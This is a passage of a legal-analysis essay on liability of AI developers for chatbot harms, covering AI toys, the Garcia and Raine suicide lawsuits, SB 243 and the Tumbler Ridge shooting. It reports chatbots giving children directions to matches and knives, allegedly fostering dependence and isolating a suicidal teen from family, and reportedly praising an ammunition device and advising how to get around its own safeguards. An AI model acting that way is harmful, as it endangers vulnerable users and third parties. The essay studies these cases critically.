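Suppose a four-year-old asks Kumma where the matches are, finds them in a kitchen drawer and burns herself badly. Her parents sue FoloToy and OpenAI in California. FoloToy would have a weak defence, but collecting damages from a company that ships from China could be difficult, so the claim against OpenAI would matter a great deal. Suppose also that the court treats the model as a product and borrows the state's rules for suppliers of raw materials.

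OpenAI would first invoke the bulk supplier rule from *Artiglio*, the breast implant case. That rule would defeat the claim if OpenAI met all four conditions.

The material must not be inherently dangerous. Asbestos is dangerous to anyone who breathes its dust, whereas Kumma's answer about knives, which mentioned a kitchen drawer and a knife block, would be harmless to an adult staying in a rented flat. A general-purpose model therefore seems more like sand than asbestos, but the flint in *Humble Sand* is a closer comparison because it became deadly in the use for which the supplier sold it. Similarly, a model that is safe enough in an office can be hazardous in a toy for small children, and OpenAI knew that companies were making such toys.

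One of Kumma's faults did come from the model itself. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weaken. That happens whether the product is a bear or a website. I don't expect a court to call the whole model inherently dangerous because of this, but it gives the family an argument that the silicone supplier in *Artiglio* never had to face.

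The buyer must also be sophisticated. FoloToy specialised in AI toys, so it presumably knew how chatbots work. But a company can know a lot about chatbots without knowing much about children, just as Johns-Manville's expertise in asbestos did not prove that it understood crocidolite. Kumma had no setting for the user's age, and Murray and colleagues could start using it without being asked for a parent's consent. OpenAI's larger difficulty is that it sells to anyone who signs up, without asking questions, so it can't know whether a buyer is an expert or a hobbyist.

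OpenAI would probably lose on the third condition, that manufacturing changes the material substantially. FoloToy added a voice, a furry body, instructions and filters, but the words a child heard were largely the words the model produced. The owner could even replace GPT-4o with another company's model from a menu. OpenAI could answer that instructions and filters change a model's behaviour a great deal, as Curio's rocket suggests. That argument is reasonable for a well-built toy, but less so for Kumma as PIRG first found it.

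OpenAI has a stronger case on the last condition, a limited role in creating the finished product, because nothing suggests that it helped design the bear. A developer that works closely with a toy company, as OpenAI may do under the partnership it announced with Mattel in 2025, would have a weaker claim to this protection. Courts have started to consider similar questions about Google. A mother suing over a companion chatbot accused the company of supplying a component.

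### Was it reasonable to rely on FoloToy?

If the bulk supplier rule did not protect OpenAI, it could still argue that it had reasonably left the precautions to FoloToy. It would start from a better position than Special Electric, the asbestos broker, which had no evidence that it relied on its buyer. OpenAI had told toymakers in its policies to protect minors, and it cited those policies when PIRG asked about toys. It could also argue that FoloToy should have known about the specific hazards, because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the problem with long conversations and anyone could discover the bear's answer about matches by asking it.

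The severity of the risk counts against OpenAI, because matches and pills can kill a small child. Under comment n, OpenAI would therefore need a positive reason to trust FoloToy, and a ticked box accepting the usage policy is a weak one.

The evidence is mixed on whether FoloToy was likely to take precautions. FoloToy had its own legal duty to sell a safe toy and a commercial reason to avoid scandal. But Murray and colleagues noted that FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust safeguards. OpenAI could have read that website, just as Special Electric could have looked at the unlabelled pipe. FoloToy also told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. That choice gave OpenAI a reason to ask how well the substitute worked, though it was not careless in itself. OpenAI also could not count on FoloToy to warn parents, since few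 people would buy a teddy bear with a label about sexual conversations. The Florida court in *Aubin* recognised the same conflict between honest warnings and sales.

The remaining factor is whether OpenAI could have warned users directly. Printed warnings are useless to a four-year-old, and Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay called it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm" in a statement carried by OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Parents often don't know what they are buying either. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from ai toy companies* criticizes toymakers for revealing too little about their models and safeguards. OpenAI could have required toymakers to disclose this information as a condition of using its models.

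OpenAI also had a more effective option than a warning. Its computers generate each reply, so it could train the model to refuse questions about matches whenever the system prompt describes a toy or a young child. Unlike a company that ships chemicals by tank truck, a developer with an API runs its product again every time a child presses the bear's paw.

### "We cannot vet every customer"

The developers' best answer is that they have far too many customers to investigate, and that the toymaker chose to put the model in a bear. The Texas court in *Humble Sand* refused to make flint suppliers investigate each buyer, which gives the first point some support. FoloToy's repair supports the second, because the company fixed the bear in under two weeks without OpenAI having to change the model for everyone else.

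A developer can find the customers making toys without vetting every customer. It can ask on the sign-up form, as Anthropic did, and then check the answers against its traffic. Suppose it has a million API accounts, and software finds that one in a thousand has a system prompt about toys or young children. At half an hour each, a reviewer could examine all 1,000 in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That is little work for a company of OpenAI's size, though it would miss some toymakers who lie or write vague prompts.

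The number of known toys is smaller still. According to NBC News, PIRG found just over 20 advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's. These claims may not all be true, since some listings misspelled the product names or named both companies' models. A developer could buy and test all of these toys.

Amazon has since tried vetting a single risky category. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the retailer removed a number of children's AI toys and now requires brands to get approval before selling them and to meet extra safety and privacy rules. It acted after more than 150 organisations and experts asked it and eBay to stop selling the toys. Franz said that Amazon had missed a few and that it was unclear how approval would work, so the example shows only that a company with a vast number of sellers can single out one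 group for closer checks.

Monitoring is harder to demand of a model developer than vetting. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published, which suggests that OpenAI's classifiers had not prompted it to act earlier. But there may have been little to detect if few people other than PIRG's testers had held such conversations with the bear. Closer monitoring would also mean examining more of what children say to their toys, and PIRG objects to how many companies receive that data. Automatic checks that keep only flagged exchanges would reduce, but not remove, this conflict between monitoring and privacy.

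A developer that bans the use of its models in toys still has these duties if it doesn't enforce the ban. Google's terms exclude products for minors, yet Murray and colleagues found a Google case study that seemed to imply that its Gemini model helped provide safeguards for Miko's toy robots for children. A developer can hardly rely on customers to obey a ban while it advertises what looks like a breach.

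Relying on FoloToy would, at most, give OpenAI a defense to the claim about warnings. The parents could also argue that OpenAI should have designed a child-safe setting for toymakers. NBC News reports that OpenAI has built a version of ChatGPT for under-18s that handles sensitive topics differently, which is some evidence that a safer alternative was feasible. A separate setting would not make the model less useful to adults, although one built for teenagers might still be unsuitable for a four-year-old.

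A developer would have more trouble defending its reliance on Alilo, which sells a plastic bunny for children aged three and up. In December 2025, when the bunny was advertised as running on a smaller version of GPT-4o, PIRG reported that it had discussed sexual practices after about 20 minutes of conversation. Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a detailed review. In November 2026, PIRG reported that the bunny had again given sexually explicit answers, along with directions for finding knives and bleach. If the bunny was still using an OpenAI model, OpenAI had known for eleven months that Alilo's safeguards had failed.

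## Chatbots offered directly to the public: the Garcia and Raine lawsuits

A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both developer and deployer. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, writes their standing instructions, runs them on its computers and sets the terms of use, so it can't argue that another deployer, such as a toymaker or a hospital, should have added the safeguards. Legal doctrines that let a supplier rely on an intermediary don't help such a company either, unless perhaps a young user's parents count as one. Companies sued over these chatbots therefore tend to argue that responsibility lies with the users, who accepted the terms or ignored a warning.

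The two best-known lawsuits came from the parents of teenagers who died by suicide.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with the character he was most attached to, and died soon afterwards.

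Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law could provide a remedy. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025).

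The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, but she held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". Some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. It did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and its characters imitated people, with stutters, an occasional "uhm", and moving dots that suggested someone was typing. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

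A missing age check is easy to separate from content. The human mannerisms are harder, because a character mostly expresses them in words.

Florida negligence law does not ordinarily make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the companies never had custody of her son. Conway found a duty in a more general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must lessen the risk or "see that sufficient precautions are taken." That wording would let a company leave some precautions to others, as long as it made sure that somebody took them.

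The companies also claimed that the First Amendment's protection of speech gave users a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the companies could assert their users' rights. But she thought they had only compared chatbots with video games and social media, without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court wondered whether people make an expressive choice when they hand a decision to such a model. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call chatbot output speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it is unprotected.

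### Why Google stayed in the case

Google did not run Character.AI, but according to Garcia, the app's founders had worked on a chatbot called LaMDA as Google engineers. Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The founders left that year and launched their own chatbot about a year later. Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing in 2023, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

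Conway applied the component parts doctrine. Google would not have been a supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property to the app. She also alleged that Google helped to integrate its models into the app by providing specialised computing without which the product could not have existed. Conway thought these allegations were enough, and contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company's work with a carmaker to design car seats did not amount to substantial participation in building the car.

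Taken alone, the argument about computing power would apply to almost any cloud supplier, since most online services would fail without one. Conway was more careful on this point when she considered a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge and substantial help, and routine business services don't count. Conway let it proceed because Google had allegedly tailored its services to this customer and known about the dangers from its own research on LaMDA.

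Google disputed all this. A Google spokesperson said in The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created or managed any component of the app. An ordinary API developer fits neither account of Google's role, because it supplies the model but may have no part in designing the product.

### No trial and no appeal

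In July 2025, Conway refused to let the companies appeal immediately (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. So no jury weighed evidence about whether the app's design caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling is an interim decision on Florida law by one federal trial judge, so other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

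The ruling still helps other families in practice, because a claimant who survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand the defendant's internal documents, and a company may prefer to settle before that happens. McWaters and Stubblefield see a wider shift from treating software as a service to treating it as a product. Lawyers do now bring claims on that basis, but one interim ruling is weak evidence that the law has changed.

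*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues against rulings like Conway's. Two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia lost their suit against its publisher because the court would not treat the book's ideas as a product. A mother who blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide lost for a similar reason. More recently, a family argued that Netflix's algorithm had steered a vulnerable girl to a series about a teenager's suicide. The court rejected the family's emphasis on design, reasoning that "Without the content, there would be no claim." Tone fears that developers facing broad liability would block whole subjects, including much useful advice about health and home repairs.

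This argument is good for general information but weaker for a long private conversation with a distressed child. Tone relies partly on the idea that people can weigh what they hear and reject it, and cites a 1959 decision about "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties". That description does not fit a 14-year-old in crisis. Tone also argues that developers can't know enough about individual users to foresee what they will do. Whether that is true depends on what the company's own systems record, a central issue in *Raine*.

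Courts have also accepted the distinction between design and content in social media cases. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in June. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. The law firm thinks AI companies have one defence fewer than Meta. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what other people post, but the firm thinks it fits poorly when the company's own model wrote the text.

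### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He later confided in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They claim, in both strict liability and negligence, that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They also sue for wrongful death, for the harm Adam suffered before he died, and under California's unfair competition law.

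In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers criticise features that they say encouraged dependence, such as a lasting memory of personal details, human-like warmth and a habit of agreeing with the user. They allege that ChatGPT supplied harmful information and discouraged Adam from letting his family see how he felt. They also rely on changes to OpenAI's written instructions for its models:

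- When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it had the model refuse to discuss self-harm.
- In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to let users who raised suicide "feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. It also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.
- In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

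The family calls this putting engagement before safety. The first change can reasonably be defended because a flat refusal can leave a distressed person feeling rejected, while a patient reply may guide them toward help. But OpenAI did not have to choose between refusing and replying patiently. A model can listen sympathetically and still withhold dangerous information, and the company can bring in a human when the signs are serious enough. Whether that would have been a feasible alternative in early 2025 is the kind of question a jury decides in a design claim.

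The family also alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm (Fortune, 2025). If that is right, the dispute is more about what OpenAI did with this information than about whether it could have known he was at risk.

### OpenAI's answer

In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years, and that he had sought help from people around him, who ignored him. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

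OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product (quoted in Booth, 2025, *The Guardian*). In its terms of use, OpenAI prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of facts. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the Raine family quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. Until more of the transcripts are public, outsiders can't judge whether the quotations are misleading. The two sides' figures are compatible. If ChatGPT made about 100 referrals, each in answer to a different flagged message, some 277 flagged messages received none. A jury would still have to decide whether a different response would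 have saved Adam Raine.

### The cases now

In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that a single judge can manage them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that, of the eight cases discussed in the motion that led to this order, five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight involved minors, so most of these claimants can't rely on the special protection that the law gives to children.

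Many more suits have followed. By August 2026 one tracker counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and Tone still considered it an open question whether courts would let the product claims go to trial. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states filed coordinated suits against the company on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the states' coordinated suits to recently settled claims against Meta. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families in such cases, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

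### A misuse that the company expected

A user's breach of the terms of use does not automatically give the manufacturer a defence. California's standard jury instruction excuses a manufacturer only if it proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that no manufacturer in its position could reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse therefore counts as the sole cause of the harm.

OpenAI will find it difficult to show that this use was unforeseeable. Its terms banned questions about self-harm, so it evidently expected some users to ask them. It had also written instructions telling its model how to reply to those users, and it ran software to detect their messages. The terms may show that OpenAI disapproved of the use, but not that it couldn't foresee it. A ladder company that forbade customers to stand on the top step would have the same difficulty if it knew that thousands did so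 every day and could see them doing it.

Contracts also give companies little protection against claims for physical injury. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller's disclaimers and limits on liability don't defeat an otherwise valid claim that a new product injured someone. This rule protects both adults and children, but only if courts treat the chatbot as a product. Minors can also usually cancel their contracts. Garcia disaffirmed any agreement her son had made with Character Technologies. Conway considered that when she let Garcia sue over his subscription fees and data, but did not decide whether the agreement had been valid.

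A user's own fault can still reduce the damages. California juries divide responsibility by percentage even in strict liability cases, and they judge a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. But it is somewhat circular to blame a suicidal person for the act that a safeguard was supposed to prevent. New Jersey's highest court refused to do so in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), where hospital staff had failed to protect a patient they knew was at risk. OpenAI could answer that a hospital takes charge of its patients and a chatbot company does not. That argument is strong for an adult who gave no sign of distress, but weaker for someone whose messages the company had flagged hundreds of times.

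OpenAI's stronger defence is probably causation. If Adam had been at serious risk for years, his parents must still show that ChatGPT caused his death.

### Age limits

OpenAI's terms allowed someone of Adam's age to use ChatGPT only with a parent's consent. Character.AI was rated 12 and over until August 2024, which indicated to parents that it was suitable for a boy of Sewell's age.

An age limit does little unless the company checks users' ages, and a company that stores conversations often has better evidence of a user's age than the date of birth the user typed in. Adam asked ChatGPT about California's rules for teenage drivers and about university admissions. Garcia alleges that her son told the therapist character he was a minor. A company that ignored such clues could hardly claim to have relied on its age limit. The clues are not conclusive, since a driving instructor might ask about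 the same driving rules, but the company could respond to them by asking for proof of age.

Companies have since shown that they can do more. Character.AI, for example, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Stricter age checks have drawbacks, because demanding identity documents from everyone reduces adults' privacy, and software that estimates ages will misjudge some adults. A company could limit these problems by giving users whose age is in doubt the teenagers' version of its chatbot until they prove their age.

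### Can a parent take the doctor's place?

Companies might hope to rely on parents as drug makers rely on doctors. Like doctors, parents know the person at risk, but they lack most of a doctor's other advantages.

| What courts assume about doctors | A parent whose child uses a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The doctor understands the drug and has received the manufacturer's warning. | May know nothing about the model's failures, or even that the child uses it. |
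| The patient can't get the drug without the doctor's decision. | Can restrict a phone, but the child can often open an account alone. |
| The doctor has a professional duty to explain the risks. | Has a general duty to look after the child, with no training in this danger. |
| The doctor is the practical channel for a warning. | Is one possible channel. The company already communicates with the child in every reply. |

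The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the failure-to-warn claim should fail because Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's technology, used parental restrictions or routinely read warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority that required Garcia to allege this. She found it sufficient that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers. The defendants could have raised the point again at trial, because under Florida law a person who didn't read the warning she was given can't claim that its wording caused her injury.

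The facts alleged in *Garcia* also show why supervision isn't enough. Sewell's parents noticed that something was wrong, found professional help and took away his phone. They did what a careful intermediary would do, but nobody had told them or his therapist about the danger, and the therapist was treating the wrong cause. If ChatGPT did discourage Adam from confiding in his family, as his parents allege, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had relied on them to supervise him.

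Parental controls could make parents better intermediaries. OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. OpenAI says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. An alert that a particular child may be in danger now is far more useful than a general warning about chatbots. But the controls work only for families that link their accounts, and a teenager can refuse the link or later end it, though the parent then finds out. The families who never set up the controls may include those who most need them. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's web page about these controls.

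Under California's test for industrial suppliers, a company would have to prove that it actually relied on parents and had good reason to. It might be able to prove this for an account linked to a parent's if it alerted the parent promptly, but for an unlinked account it would have no intermediary to rely on. Even an ideal alert would not be a defense to a claim that the chatbot was defectively designed.

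### Warnings that users see

Terms of service are a poor way to warn users. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. The students had little at stake, but people signing up for a free chatbot may not read any more carefully.

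A warning inside the conversation has a better chance of working, provided the model gives one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) checked how often models told users that AI was no substitute for medical advice. They put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025, gave 1,500 medical images to models that can interpret pictures, and searched the replies for disclaimers.

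| | Earlier models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to medical questions with a disclaimer | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Replies about medical images with a disclaimer | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

A person who asked 100 medical questions would have seen about 26 disclaimers in 2022 and one in 2025. The study counted only what the models wrote, so it would have missed small print that the app displays under every chat. It also did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. Users soon stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer, and it doesn't show which answers are wrong. The decline still makes it harder for developers to blame users for trusting their products, because models became more fluent and persuasive over the same years, which gave users more reason to trust a wrong answer.

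Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. A disclaimer might help OpenAI in such a case, but a specific instruction to seek urgent care for his symptoms would have helped him more than a reminder that ChatGPT is not a doctor.

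Referrals to crisis services are more specific than disclaimers, so OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals matters. But repetition can also count against the company, because after the fiftieth referral it has good reason to think that referrals aren't working. Under the reasoning in *Lance v. Wyeth*, it might then have to take stronger action.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, gives some of these duties to the operator, defined as whoever makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. OpenAI built ChatGPT for general use, so it may dispute whether ChatGPT qualifies, but the definition depends on what a chatbot can do.

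An operator must:

- tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services;
- disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
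- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Because the statute imposes these duties, the operator can't avoid them by having users accept different terms. Nor is it excused from maintaining a protocol when a teenager falsely says his suicidal thoughts are research for a novel. The law also leaves the operator's other legal duties in place, so complying with it would not end a negligence claim like the Raines'.

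The duties towards minors apply only when the operator *knows* that the user is a minor, so an operator that never checks ages would owe the break reminders to fewer children than one that checks carefully. The RISE Act's documentation rule has the same weakness. An ordinary negligence claim could partly close this gap, because courts would also consider what the company should have known.

The crisis protocol protects adults too, which matters for the many claimants whose relatives were over 18. But the law gives operators a lot of freedom in writing the protocol. A chatbot could give the required referral and then continue the same conversation, which is much of what the Raines complain about. From July 2027 operators must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, but those figures won't show how many people followed a referral.

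## Users who harm other people: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and liability for misuse

The *Garcia* and *Raine* lawsuits concern harm to the users themselves. When a user harms someone else, the victim has not accepted the company's terms or seen its warnings, so the company can't argue that the victim ignored them. It can blame the user, but the user may be dead, anonymous or too poor to pay damages.

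On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

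### What OpenAI knew, and when it would call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account. Her posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by CKOM. Staff considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police, then closed the account without a referral. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

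OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* sets out the company's earlier rule. Reviewers could ban people who were planning to harm others, and might refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It makes sense to require more evidence for a police report than for a ban, because a mistaken ban harms an innocent person much less than a mistaken report. But once a company bans a user, it stops seeing what she writes, so it can't tell whether a vague threat later becomes an imminent one.

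OpenAI had another chance because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. The company had a system for spotting banned users who returned, but it found this account only after the authorities released her name.

O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the shooting, said that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider violence imminent. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the June account under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still sets the threshold at an "imminent and credible risk", so the company has kept much the same wording but interprets it more broadly.

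The timing of these changes could matter in court. American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence with precautions the defendant took after the injury. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If the broader criteria were already in use when the shooting happened, the families could ask why nobody had applied them to accounts banned under the old ones. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for such a review in March, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year.

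### The lawsuits

Relatives of the victims began suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in California in April. In September, 30 more people sued, including teachers and students who had been at the school (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The government of British Columbia sued on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Altman had already written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

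OpenAI wants the California court to dismiss the cases so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. In one motion, quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), OpenAI said that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This argument concerns where to hold the trial, but it also suggests how OpenAI may contest causation. If other institutions knew more about Van Rootselaar than OpenAI did and still didn't stop her, a call from OpenAI might not have prevented the shooting.

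On 3 December Judge Corley ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations, effective 8 December, but let the parties withhold those about weapons and explosives for now. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, a company would struggle to cite the Act as a reason for not warning the police.

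Corley also wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. *Mother Jones* magazine, relying on unnamed sources, had reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made, suggested improvements to it, and advised her on how to get around ChatGPT's own safeguards.

If the logs confirm that the company's product helped to plan the attack, the families will have a more conventional claim than the one that the company should have called the police. The company would owe the ordinary duty of reasonable care, because its own conduct added to the risk. But American law generally does not require anyone to stop a stranger from hurting a third person, so a company that only read about the plan would have no duty to act unless courts recognise an exception.

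### Therapists and the duty to protect

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did so. The court held that a therapist who realises, or ought to realise, that a patient is likely to attack a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose some form of this duty on therapists, and 17 that allow but don't require them to disclose a threat.

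Lior, a law professor, argues that courts should consider a similar duty for AI companies. The *Tarasoff* duty rests on special knowledge of a danger and a particular responsibility for the person who poses it, and a chatbot company may have both. The company may also have less reason than a therapist to stay silent, since therapists owe patients strict confidentiality and software companies generally don't owe it to users. Lior would start with a narrow duty covering conversations that automated systems flag as potentially dangerous. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it.

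Nothing public so far shows that the attacker had identified the school or a victim by June 2025, so even a therapist who heard the same things might have had no duty under the Californian rule. Some courts outside California ask only whether the harm was foreseeable. An AI duty would probably need that broader test, because a person who describes a shooting to a chatbot may never name anyone.

*Tarasoff* also shows that notifying the police may not prevent an attack. Poddar's doctors notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police questioned him, thought him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. British Columbia will need evidence about what its police would have done with a report from OpenAI, such as whether they could have searched the house or taken away guns.

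### False alarms

Lior's first worry is that even trained psychotherapists have trouble predicting violence, and a company's reviewers know a user only through text. Prediction is harder still because so few users are planning attacks. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The company's software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 72 of the 90 real cases. The police receive about 1,072 names, and only one in 15 belongs to somebody planning violence.

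Most people would probably accept 1,000 unnecessary police visits to prevent 72 attacks, though a visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. But if companies could be sued for failing to report a user and not for reporting too readily, their reviewers would have a strong reason to pass doubtful cases to the police. If reviewers dismissed only 90% of the false alarms, the police would receive the names of 10,000 harmless people, and officers with that many reports to check might miss the real threats.

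Another objection to a duty to report is privacy, because the duty gives companies a reason to read more of their users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and legal troubles, and a government could collect and misuse whatever companies find. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

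A badly drafted duty could also discourage companies from monitoring users. If a company is responsible only for what it knows, it can avoid responsibility by not looking. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, because AI companies already know that serious harm happens. Courts could ask what a reasonable company would have found, as in California's test for industrial suppliers. But that standard also pushes companies towards more surveillance, so the law can't fully address both wilful blindness and surveillance.

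A workable compromise would require a company to run reasonable detection software, have trained people review serious flags against written criteria, and watch for banned users who return. The company would not be liable merely because a reviewer who followed that process made the wrong call. OpenAI might still lose under this rule because of the second account and the possible delay in applying its new criteria to old bans. The 17 states that permit but do not require therapists to disclose threats offer a milder model, but OpenAI already considered itself free to call the police in June 2025 and did not.

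### When the user can't pay

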